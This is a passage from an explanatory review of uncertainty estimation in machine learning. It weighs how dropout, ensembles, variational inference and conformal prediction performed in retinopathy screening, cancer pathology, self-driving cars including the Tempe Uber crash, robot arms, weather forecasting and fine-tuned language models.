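The methods that had looked safest in the US no longer ranked cases well by uncertainty in India. Dropout was the best single network on US scans, so a hospital choosing by US results would have picked it. On Indian scans, however, its referrals caught no larger a share of its errors than the plain network's referrals caught of its own. Variational inference was the least accurate of the four methods in the US but ranked cases best in India. An ensemble of three variational networks did better still. After it referred half the Indian scans, it was 93.7 per cent accurate on the rest, compared with 87.6 per cent for the plain network. This is a success for Bayesian methods, although nobody could have predicted from the US data which method would succeed.

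The plain network's most confident answers on the Indian scans were no more accurate than its others. It was 86.2 per cent accurate on all the scans and 85.4 per cent accurate on the 30 per cent it was most certain about. A hospital that checked only AUC, the usual measure, would have missed this problem and thought the network worked better in India, where its AUC before any referral was 0.922, than in the United States, where it was 0.874.

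Band and colleagues found that referral improved markedly when they used a few hundred labelled Indian scans to choose the training settings, without training on those scans. This approach works if the hospital knows about the shift in advance and can pay for labels, but Gal had hoped to use uncertainty to detect shifts that nobody had foreseen.

### More severe disease

In another test, Band and colleagues trained networks only on scans of eyes with no, mild or moderate disease, then ran them on 3,524 scans of severe disease. The right answer was always "diseased", so each error would have sent home a patient with severe disease.

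| Method | Severe cases missed, no referral (%) | Missed among the rest after referring half (%) | AUROC for telling severe scans from familiar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 25.6 | 6.8 | 0.440 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 13.6 | 0.5 | 0.349 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 25.5 | 10.2 | 0.568 |
| Radial variational ensemble | 45.6 | 42.0 | 0.797 |

Dropout did best by a wide margin, and the deep ensemble did no better than the plain network, although ensembles usually beat dropout under shift. Dropout was also the worst at detecting that the scans were unfamiliar. Severe disease looks like a stronger form of moderate disease, so dropout's predictions were more certain for severe disease than for scans like those it was trained on, and most of them were right. The radial ensemble, which uses a variant of variational inference, was the best at detecting unfamiliar scans but missed nearly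 half the patients. A method can therefore be good at OOD detection and bad at referral, or the reverse.

The figures after referral are too favourable to dropout in one way. They come from referring half of the severe scans, but a clinic would rank severe and healthy scans together by uncertainty. Dropout was unusually certain about severe disease, so a clinic that referred half of all its scans would probably refer fewer than half of the severe ones.

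All three retinopathy studies measure only the model's errors on scans that are not referred to a doctor. They show that uncertainty can often identify the scans that need a second look, but a fair test of whether referral improves safety must also count doctors' errors on the referred scans.

### Softmax confidence under a single protocol

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, objected that four separate fields were studying the same problem, each with its own tests. Tests for out-of-distribution detection, for example, reward a detector for flagging unusual images even if the classifier gets them right, and for passing familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

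Their alternative scores the classifier and its confidence together. It takes the error rate on the cases the classifier keeps and averages it over all referral rates, much as the *probly* benchmark averaged accuracy. A method can do well by making fewer mistakes or by giving its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers, and either one reduces the number of errors that nobody notices. The table shows some of these averages, in per cent, for a convolutional network and for a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet. "Averaged confidence" is the softmax confidence after averaging 50 dropout runs.

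| Test | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, averaged confidence | Convolutional, epistemic part | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, new places | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.5 |
| Wild animals, unknown species | 21.7 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 26.7 | 16.3 |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 14.3 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 30.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 9.3 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

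Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. This is slightly unfair to dropout, because they counted its averaged confidence as a form of softmax confidence. That score was often the best for the convolutional network, and for the transformer on unknown animals it was far better than plain softmax confidence. But on the tissue slides, dropout raised the transformer's average error from 6.3 to 30.4 per cent, which is too high for hospital use.

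The epistemic part of the uncertainty did worse than averaged confidence from the same runs in every row. It gave no advantage even on unknown species, the case it was meant for. Replacing the convolutional network with the transformer usually made a larger difference than changing the score, as it did on the corrupted images, but it didn't help with wild animals.

The study also found that rounding had made softmax confidence perform worse in comparisons. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds any that are very close to 1 to exactly 1, so those cases can no longer be ranked against each other. On one set of ImageNet photographs, this happened to more than half of the transformer's answers. Storing the numbers with 64 bits raised the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones from 0.889 to 0.944, with no change to the network. Rounding had little effect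 on convolutional networks, so it can't explain the poor softmax results in the retinopathy studies.

The deep ensemble's tiny lead over a single network in the *probly* test of selective prediction points the same way.

### Deferring to a person who also makes mistakes

Chow's rule changes if the person can be wrong. Let h be the chance that the doctor misreads a particular case. Referral is then worthwhile when

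(p − h) × C_error > C_referral

A machine that has only p can't apply this rule. Suppose half of the 2,000 referred scans in the earlier example are blurred and the other half show a rare but obvious condition.

| Scans | Machine's errors | Doctors' errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 blurred | 250 | 300 |
| 1,000 rare condition | 170 | 30 |

Referring both groups gives 510 errors in total, including the 180 on the scans that the machine keeps. Referring only the scans with the rare condition gives 460 and halves the doctors' work. The machine makes mistakes most often on the blurred scans, but doctors do even worse on them.

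Distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty could help decide which cases to hand to a doctor. A blurred scan is hard for everyone, but a doctor may easily recognize a condition missing from the model's training data. However, the scores for the two kinds of uncertainty ranked images in nearly the same order in Mucsányi and colleagues' tests, so they may not separate these cases in practice.

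Learned deferral instead estimates the person's errors from records. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023, works with an existing diagnostic system without retraining it. It uses past cases, each with the system's score, the clinician's reading and the true outcome, to learn in which score ranges the system has been more reliable and in which the clinician has. On past UK mammograms, it reduced false alarms by 25 per cent compared with the usual reading by two people, with no increase in missed cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent.

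This comes closer than the retinopathy studies to testing machine and person together, and it required no posterior. However, both error rates come from past cases. A new scanner can change the machine's errors, and new staff can change the clinicians'. Doctors may also read differently once they know that a case was too hard for the machine.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of possible labels. Unlike a Bayesian neural network, it guarantees that the set will contain the right label in, say, 95 per cent of cases. If the set contains more than one label, the system can refer the case to a person.

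Suppose a hospital has 99 tissue slides with known diagnoses that the classifier did not train on:

1. For each slide, subtract the probability that the classifier gives to the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 95th smallest. Say it is 0.7.
3. For a new slide, keep every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3, which is 1 minus 0.7.

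A slide with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gets one diagnosis, while a slide with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both and goes to a pathologist. If the new slide comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 lowest, and if it is, the set of diagnoses includes the right one.

The argument holds for any classifier. A bad one still meets the guarantee but refers more cases. The guarantee also applies only on average over all cases. With two possible diagnoses, a set containing both is always right, so all the errors are among patients who get a single diagnosis. If 50 of 1,000 patients get a wrong set and the system refers 500, the error rate among the other 500 is 10 per cent.

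This condition, called exchangeability, requires the new case and the calibration cases to be like draws from one shuffled pack. A new scanner breaks it, because the classifier's results on the 99 old slides no longer show how it will do on new ones. The classifier's 300 confident errors would each produce a single, wrong diagnosis, and the 95 per cent guarantee would no longer apply. Conformal prediction's guarantee therefore holds only in conditions where deferral was already fairly reliable.

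In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to protect this condition with a method from Bayesian deep learning. Their system, TRUECAM, tells two types of lung cancer apart on tissue slides. It uses SNGP, the distance-aware network, to screen out slides unlike the training data, discards ambiguous parts of each slide, and applies conformal prediction to what is left. The journal version appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026.

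With coverage set at 95 per cent, TRUECAM cut the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than 4 and gave no answer for about 15. The original network was wrong for about 16 per cent of patients, so 14 errors imply a group of roughly 90, of whom TRUECAM handed over about one in six. Part of the gain came from better predictions, because SNGP alone raised accuracy from 84.3 to 87.5 per cent before any case was referred.

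With conformal prediction added, the plain network, a dropout network and SNGP all reached their target coverage. The choice of uncertainty method affected how often the system could give a single answer. At the 95 per cent level, SNGP did so for 31 per cent more of the small image tiles than dropout did. SNGP, a descendant of the Bayesian programme, therefore has a modest, practical role. Its better score reduces the pathologists' workload, while conformal prediction provides the coverage guarantee.

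In another test, half of the slides came from cancers outside the lung. The original networks often labelled these as lung cancer, but TRUECAM detected them and kept its error rate the same. A small change in how a laboratory stains its slides would be harder to detect than tissue from another organ. For the large pretrained networks, Zhang, Wang and colleagues assumed that each hospital would train and test on its own data, which avoids much of the shift between training and test data.

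### What people do with an uncertainty score

A machine can also show its uncertainty to a doctor who reads every case. In *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues trained ensembles of evidential networks on 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients to outline meningiomas, a common type of brain tumour. The tool also marks where each outline is uncertain and gives a range for the tumour's volume. If a tumour seems to have grown from 10 to 11 millilitres but each measurement could be off by 2, a doctor has little reason to operate because of that change.

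In July 2026, UCSF's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis* reported that on 68 test scans, the uncertain areas matched those that neuroradiologists had found ambiguous. The volume estimates were well calibrated, and a check on 353 patients from elsewhere confirmed that the method generalised. Evidential networks had done badly at OOD detection in the *probly* benchmark, but outlining an ambiguous tumour edge is a different task. Combining networks of different designs also improved the calibration of the volume ranges. Agreement with experts about which areas are hard is a reasonable first test of such a tool, but it doesn't show whether doctors who see the maps treat patients better. A map that marks only what an expert already finds doubtful may change few decisions.

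Results for a mammography tool have the same gap. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system, presented at a radiology conference in December, that tells radiologists how reliable its reading of a mammogram is. It is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. The system was associated with 93 per cent sensitivity, and 94.6 per cent of its negative results were correct, but neither figure measures automation bias. The second figure also suggests that cancer was more common among these patients than in routine screening. Fewer than 1 per cent of women at a routine screening have breast cancer, so a program that called every mammogram clear would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

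Confidence scores have done less well in experiments on people's decisions. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy at IBM asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on it more when it was high, as they should, but their final predictions became no more accurate. The researchers suggested that people can only correct a model's mistakes if they have information the model lacks; in terms of Chow's rule, h was too close to p.

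*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of presenting an AI system's performance. Telling people the system's overall accuracy, the most common approach in practice, did not improve their decisions. Telling them how it had performed on similar earlier cases did improve their decisions, most of all when the system was confident and wrong, though participants did not report understanding the system any better.

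The new scanner produced confident errors, which neither a softmax score nor agreement between networks can reveal. A record of similar cases might reveal them if it includes cases from the new scanner whose outcomes doctors have since confirmed. No such record exists for the first patients after a scanner change, and someone still has to decide which past cases count as similar.

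## Which working systems came to use it?

Driving is the hardest test of the 2017 claims about better decisions and real-time use, because a self-driving car has only seconds to respond to an uncertain prediction. A hospital can leave a doubtful scan until a doctor has time to read it.

### A Bayesian network at the wheel

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, including Gal, used Bayesian neural networks to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each network turned a small greyscale camera image directly into a steering angle, without the separate perception and prediction stages that McAllister and colleagues had in mind. Michelmore's team compared Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, applying each only to the last few layers.

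To measure confidence, they sampled many sets of weights and calculated the share of the resulting networks that steered close to the chosen angle. Suppose a parked car blocks the road, and half the sampled networks steer left around it while half steer right. Confidence is about 0.5 for either side, and averaging the two angles would steer straight into the parked car.

The simulated car slowed down and alerted its operator when confidence was below 0.7, and braked and asked the operator to take over when it was below 0.6. It also slowed down when confidence was adequate but mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, was high.

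In the main test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. With variational inference, the estimated probability of a safe run in unfamiliar conditions was 0.00 without the warnings and 0.90 with them, with a margin of error of 0.05 for the second figure. In the conditions it had trained on, the car had a safety score of 1.00 and never stopped to request help.

This is direct evidence that an uncertainty signal can prevent collisions, but the researchers chose the thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose as cars approached the obstacle. Engineers can only do that for a hazard they already know about. The study also didn't compare the warnings with the network's own softmax output. The car became safer by stopping, which is sensible in front of a parked car, but it is unknown how often the system would stop for harmless, unfamiliar scenes.

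A second experiment measured how well the networks steered through a roundabout in different weather. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the clear weather used for training, but it failed badly in rain. Its overall probability of staying within the safe area was 0.58, compared with 0.91 for variational inference and 0.77 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

The "statistical guarantees" in the title concern the number of simulated runs. To estimate a probability to within θ, with at most a chance γ of a larger error, the formula requires

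n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With both set to 0.05, this comes to 738 runs. The guarantee covers only the conditions in the simulator, and a margin of 0.05 is far too wide for real traffic. By this formula, a margin of one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion runs, although other methods need fewer. The formula also sets the number of weight samples for each camera image. Running 738 copies of the last few layers takes much less computation than running 738 whole networks, but it is still a lot for one steering decision.

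### The crash in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's report lists the labels the car's software gave her in the last seconds before the crash and the paths it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
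| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed her label, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

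The changing labels were themselves a sign of uncertainty, and they could be detected without a posterior. They also came early enough to be useful. The car was 74 metres away at 3.9 seconds before impact, and still about 50 metres away when the labels finished alternating between "vehicle" and "other". Within the software's own limits on braking, it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres.

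The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The safety driver was supposed to intervene, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. According to Fortune (2019), the driver was watching a video on a mobile device. By the end of the delay, braking within the permitted limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

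The crash supports part of McAllister and colleagues' argument, because one stage of the system produced uncertain results and the next stage did not take the uncertainty into account. But ordinary class probabilities and a continuous record of the pedestrian's position could have provided the same information. Uber's repairs were of this kind. The new software keeps an object's history when its label changes, and it brakes as hard as permitted even when that can only make a crash less severe. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

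As with the Tesla in Florida, engineers had limited automatic braking to avoid false alarms. A better uncertainty score would have helped only if it raised few enough false alarms for the engineers to let it control the brakes.

### What driving companies publish

In 2021, Bayesian uncertainty was still rare in computer vision applications. *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) listed 16 applications, including fruit-picking robots, pedestrian tracking and self-driving cars. Only a breast-cancer detector used an ensemble, and its developers used it for extra accuracy and ignored the disagreement among its models. Bayesian versions of several popular detection networks already existed, but Valdenegro-Toro considered the computation they required the biggest barrier to adoption. The list was a small selection, however, and its entry on self-driving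 cars cited one paper from 2016, so it provides little evidence of what car companies ran privately.

Kendall co-founded the self-driving company Wayve in 2017. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, the company grew out of his doctoral research at Cambridge and was built on the idea that a single network should learn the whole driving task. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall says that developers can't just add data "and hope that hallucinations go away". He proposes an architecture that is safe by design and a "behavioral safety case", meaning organised evidence that the car behaves safely. Wayve researchers have also published networks that predict several possible futures for a traffic scene, which captures uncertainty about what other road users will do. It is unclear from these accounts which signal,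 if any, makes a Wayve car fall back to a safer action.

Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, has published more about its safeguards. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every route the driving model proposes, as a backstop against routes that would break a traffic law, exceed a physical limit or risk a collision. This system responds to danger in the proposed route, so it can work whether or not the driving model is uncertain.

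According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving model's explicit descriptions of objects and road features make this check possible. If the check relies on those descriptions alone, it could miss an object that the driving model missed.

Waymo adds a vision-language model for unfamiliar scenes. The model combines image recognition with general knowledge learned from text and pictures. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear, and the model can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control, so a faster network handles immediate reactions. Like pretraining, adding the vision-language model makes fewer situations unfamiliar to the car.

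Waymo has reported more than a tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. This is the most important outcome in the driving record, but it reflects the whole system, including its sensors, maps and choice of roads. Neither post describes an epistemic uncertainty score or an out-of-distribution detector. The cars may still use one, but nobody outside the company can credit the safety record to it without that information.

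Waymo's researchers have used ensembles outside the car. In *Scaling Motion Forecasting Models with Ensemble Distillation* (2024), Ettinger, Goel and colleagues combined many networks that predict how road users will move, then trained a small network to imitate the ensemble. The small network kept much of the accuracy with a fraction of the computation. Limited computing power in the car favours this approach, but if the small network learns only the ensemble's combined forecast, it loses the disagreement between members that could serve as a warning.

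### When cars ask for help

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car can ask a remote worker for information and may use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request took a minute, the workers could answer 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car. The arrangement therefore depends on few cars needing help at once.

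In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a backlog of requests left some waiting so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if each car acts as though it were alone.

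The studies of medical referral assumed a fixed workload, but unfamiliar conditions can affect a whole fleet at once. A more sensitive detector of unfamiliar scenes might have made the disruption during the blackout worse by generating a request at every dark junction. Waymo's remedy was to give cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively" and make fewer requests.

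Companies mostly keep secret how often their self-driving vehicles ask for help in normal traffic. Senator Markey's office asked seven American companies about this in February 2026. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, replied only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Its trucks may ask for help with an unusual road closure, for example, and if nobody answers, they carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, also declined to give a figure and argued that such numbers could mislead because companies measure them differently. Without these rates, outsiders can't judge whether the vehicles ask about the right cases or how many workers they need.

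### What the safety standards ask for

The international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when every part of a car works as designed, for example when a camera system has never learned to recognise a trailer from the side. Developers must look for conditions that trigger such failures, test the car in known dangerous situations, and gather evidence that unknown ones are rare enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI components. It calls for a safety argument that covers requirements, training data, testing and monitoring after release.

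Both documents allow an uncertainty estimate as one safeguard among several, but neither requires a Bayesian network. A company can also limit where its cars drive. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that each new area brings "new potential areas of uncertainty and risk", and describes internal safety boards that decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before cars start operating there. People make this assessment before deployment, whereas the 2017 proposal relied on the car to detect its own uncertainty while driving.

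### Robots that follow instructions

In 2026, robotics researchers took a new interest in epistemic uncertainty. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the cup and place it in the box", and produce movements for a robot arm. Many give no probability for their actions, so they have no equivalent of softmax confidence.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measured the disagreement between two such models. They fine-tuned one pretrained model twice on the same data in different orders. Each copy starts from random noise and turns it into a planned movement in ten steps. At every step, it calculates a velocity v, which is the direction and size of the next change to the plan. The uncertainty score compares these velocities:

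score = average over steps of [s / (1 − s)] × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Here s rises from 0 for pure noise towards 1 for a finished plan, so later steps get more weight. Under idealised conditions, the score equals the KL divergence between the two models' probability distributions over movements. The average divergence between pairs of models is an approximate upper bound on the mutual information.

The researchers recorded the scores of successful runs and used conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold. They then introduced unfamiliar objects, camera angles and layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that didn't. It was 72 per cent across simulated and real tasks, compared with 64 per cent for the best existing method. The alarm did not go off in 81 per cent of successful runs, which implies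 that it went off in about 63 per cent of failed ones.

Two detectors that checked only for unfamiliar observations raised no alarm in just 58 and 54 per cent of successful runs, often flagging changes the robot could handle. Disagreement between models was better at distinguishing harmless changes from harmful ones, as its advocates had hoped.

The next table shows what this cost on a real robot arm.

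| Source of disagreement | Balanced accuracy | Added time (milliseconds) | Total time compared with the robot model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 0.78 | 251 | 2.48 times |
| Two models | 0.73 | 89 | 1.53 times |
| Two models, fewest calculations | 0.70 | 32 | 1.19 times |
| One model with random changes to its weights | 0.68 | 29 | 1.17 times |

This is far less than the fifty-fold slowdown that Kendall and Gal reported. For a slow-moving arm, the claim that uncertainty can be estimated in real time now looks sound. The extra models still need training and memory, and a car has less time to react than an arm does.

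Römer and colleagues also used disagreement to decide which new demonstrations to collect from people. On three real tasks, 150 demonstrations chosen this way gave an average success rate of 47 per cent, against 39 per cent for the best alternative. This result is notable because demonstrations are expensive and epistemic uncertainty had been a poor guide to labelling in the *probly* tests. Here there was more missing data to detect, because the models had learned some tasks much better than others.

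Other experiments found competitive methods that need less computation. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) made small random changes to one model's weights and measured how much its planned movements changed. Over 6,000 simulated runs, this measure distinguished failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.866. A method that left the weights unchanged and measured the variety of movements the model generated reached 0.843.

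Lee and Har trained a model to pick up a green cup with a real robot arm, then gave it a black one. A simple novelty detector did best, with an AUROC of 0.948 against 0.862 for randomly changing the model's weights. The test had only 50 runs, and it covered a single task, so anything unusual was more likely to mean failure than in Römer and colleagues' tests. The size of the random changes also had to be tuned to the robot. In a preliminary test with the green cup, the AUROC was 0.750 at a strength of 0.1 but 0.400, worse than guessing, at 0.3. In simulation, the best strength had been 0.6. Engineers therefore need some failed runs to tune the method, which can be costly on a real robot.

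Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, estimated uncertainty using a single model. They compared the features of each new situation with those of the training demonstrations and used the variance of a Gaussian process as an uncertainty score. The score is close to 0 when the demonstrations cover the situation well and close to 1 when the situation is far from all of them. It worked about as well as a two-model ensemble for predicting task failures and choosing new demonstrations, and it was up to 50 times faster. DDU had produced a similar result for image classifiers.

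Their test of deferral was unusually complete. The robot model deferred to a stronger model, which could also fail, in the starting situations where it was most uncertain, and the researchers measured the actual change in success. The single-model score again matched or beat the ensemble's. But Keller and colleagues caution that a score does well on the standard benchmark mainly by identifying which tasks had few demonstrations. The score is much less informative about which attempts at the same task will fail.

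An alarm must also come early enough to act on. *LM-X* (2026) reports that a sudden rise in the predicted variance of a robot's actions came on average 1.54 seconds before failure, with false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs. That may be long enough to halt an arm, but a factory that sent a worker to every alarm would interrupt one successful job in ten. All these robot results come from simulators and laboratories, and most measure only whether an alarm was right, not what happened afterwards.

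### Uber's business forecasts

Before the Tempe crash, a different part of Uber was already using Monte Carlo dropout in a network that predicted quantities such as the number of trips in a city on a given day. Lingxue Zhu and Nikolay Laptev described the system in 2017. Repeated dropout runs provided a range around each prediction, and if the real number fell outside it, the system flagged a possible anomaly for people to investigate.

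The ranges were meant to contain the actual value 95 per cent of the time. With dropout only in the part of the network that made the final prediction, they contained it about 78 per cent of the time. Adding dropout to the part that summarised past data raised this to about 90 per cent. Dropout therefore captured a useful part of the uncertainty, but to reach 95 per cent Zhu and Laptev also added an ordinary measure of error, the typical size of the network's errors on held-out data.

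In a test on 100 business measures, the system caught all 17 genuine anomalies that people had identified and raised four false alarms. The uncertainty calculation took less than ten milliseconds per measure. The test was small, but it covered the signal, the action and the result, which few of the driving examples do.

### German breast screening

Christian Leibig, who led the 2017 study of dropout and retinopathy, later worked on breast screening at the German company Vara. The system he and colleagues described in 2022 also refers uncertain cases to radiologists, but it selects them by applying two thresholds to an ordinary score for how suspicious a mammogram looks, not by using Bayesian uncertainty. It marks scans that score below the lower threshold as normal and warns of possible cancer in those above the upper one. Radiologists decide on the rest without its advice.

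Leibig and colleagues tested this rule on past scans from about 83,000 examinations outside the training data. When the AI decided every case, it was less accurate than the average radiologist. When it decided only the clear cases, 63 per cent of the total, and left the rest to a radiologist, the share of cancers detected was 2.6 percentage points higher than for the radiologist alone, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 1.0 point higher. A simple score was good enough to decide which cases to defer, though the study combined recorded decisions and didn't observe radiologists working with the system.

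The PRAIM study, published in 2025, covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists using the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

Radiologists in PRAIM still read the scans marked as normal and made the final decision. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but its score was above the upper threshold, the system displayed a warning to prompt a second look. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The system issued them when its confidence was high, which is the reverse of the deferral that Gal had proposed.

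### Weather forecasts

Separately trained networks have their clearest operational role in weather forecasting. Meteorologists have run ensembles of physical simulations since the 1990s, so they already had uses for a range of possible forecasts. In 2025, Ferran Alet and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented an AI version, a deep ensemble of four networks, and used the differences between them to represent epistemic uncertainty.

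Most of the variety within a forecast comes from random numbers fed into each network. Each new draw alters the network's calculations and produces a different but plausible development of the weather. These differences represent aleatoric uncertainty. In a set of 56 forecasts, for example, each of the four networks would supply 14. Training rewards the networks for matching the range of weather that occurs, so the spread doesn't depend only on differences between the four networks.

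Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began to use the cyclone version in 2025, and *Nature* published an account of its operational use in September 2026. From its set of tracks, they can see whether a storm is likely to follow one route or might take either of two. In preliminary figures for the 2025 Atlantic season, its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of about 165 nautical miles, compared with about 360 for the main American physical model. These figures measure the accuracy of the central forecast, not the value of the spread. The width of the cone on the centre's public maps is based on the centre's own forecast errors over the previous five years, not on the spread of any ensemble.

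### Why some fields found it easier

Forecasters can check a trip forecast against the actual number of trips the next day, and a storm forecast within a week. If ranges that should contain 95 per cent of outcomes contain only 80 per cent, engineers notice and can widen them, as Zhu and Laptev did using held-out errors. After a shift in the data, new outcomes arrive quickly enough to correct the ranges again. A car company collects plenty of data on ordinary driving, but serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a warning score still works in a new city.

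False alarms also do little harm in these fields. An analyst who investigates a normal number loses a few minutes, and a hurricane forecaster who considers an unlikely track loses less. In German screening, radiologists would have read the mammograms anyway. A car that stops at a junction, however, can block traffic or cause a collision, and when many cars stop at once, the people meant to help them can't keep up.

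The type of output may matter as much. An image classifier already outputs probabilities, so a Bayesian method has to improve on them. A standard network that predicts tomorrow's trips outputs a single number, and many robot models output a single planned movement. Engineers have to add something to get a range, and repeated runs with dropout or a second network are easy to add.

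## What is left of it in large language models?

Large language models don't fit the 2017 proposal well. An image classifier learns from a known collection of photographs, so engineers can say which inputs come from elsewhere. A language model learns from so much of the web that few questions come from a clearly different source. It more often fails on a missing fact within a familiar subject, such as the birthday of a little-known scientist. Its answers are free text, so uncertainty can't be measured across a fixed list of classes. It also has billions of weights, and seven billion take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so an ensemble of five such models would need 70 gigabytes and five very expensive training runs.

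Some researchers kept the posterior but computed it for only a small part of the model. Others dropped the posterior and estimated uncertainty from the model's answers or internal activity.

### Bayesian adapters

Engineers often adapt a pretrained language model to a new task with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They leave each pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and train a small addition to it, the product of two narrow matrices B and A:

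W = W₀ + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter for that matrix has 65,536 weights, few enough to make a posterior practical.

Yang, Robeyns, Wang and Aitchison (2023) argued in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that a posterior is most useful during fine-tuning. Large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, but they become overconfident when fine-tuned on small datasets. The group's method, Laplace-LoRA, applied the Laplace approximation to adapters with about six million weights, which were added to a Llama 2 model with seven billion.

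The tests of Laplace-LoRA used six sets of common-sense questions, each with a few fixed answers. The probabilities of answer tokens such as "A" or "True" can then be treated as an ordinary softmax, which avoids the problem of free text. On the smallest set, ordinary fine-tuning had an expected calibration error of 31.2 percentage points. An ensemble of three adapters reduced it to 24.7, and Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 2.1. Accuracy stayed close to 67 per cent.

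The ensemble was a weak baseline. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for tuning, they also tried temperature scaling, which adds a single parameter. Averaged over the six tasks, the calibration error was 18.0 points for ordinary fine-tuning, 6.4 with temperature scaling and 4.8 with Laplace-LoRA. Temperature scaling therefore achieved almost nine tenths of Laplace-LoRA's improvement. However, Laplace-LoRA can be tuned on the training data alone, which matters when there are too few examples to set any aside.

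Calibration again got worse when the test data differed from the training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on simple science questions and tested it on law, where it was about 37 per cent accurate. Laplace-LoRA lowered the calibration error on the law questions from 35.2 to 24.7 points, but the model was still badly overconfident.

Later methods sample different adapters. *BLoB* (2024) applies variational inference to the weights in A. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, avoid any further training, in a method that they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025:

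1. Take an adapter that someone has already trained.
2. Add random noise to its weights, with one number, σ, setting the amount.
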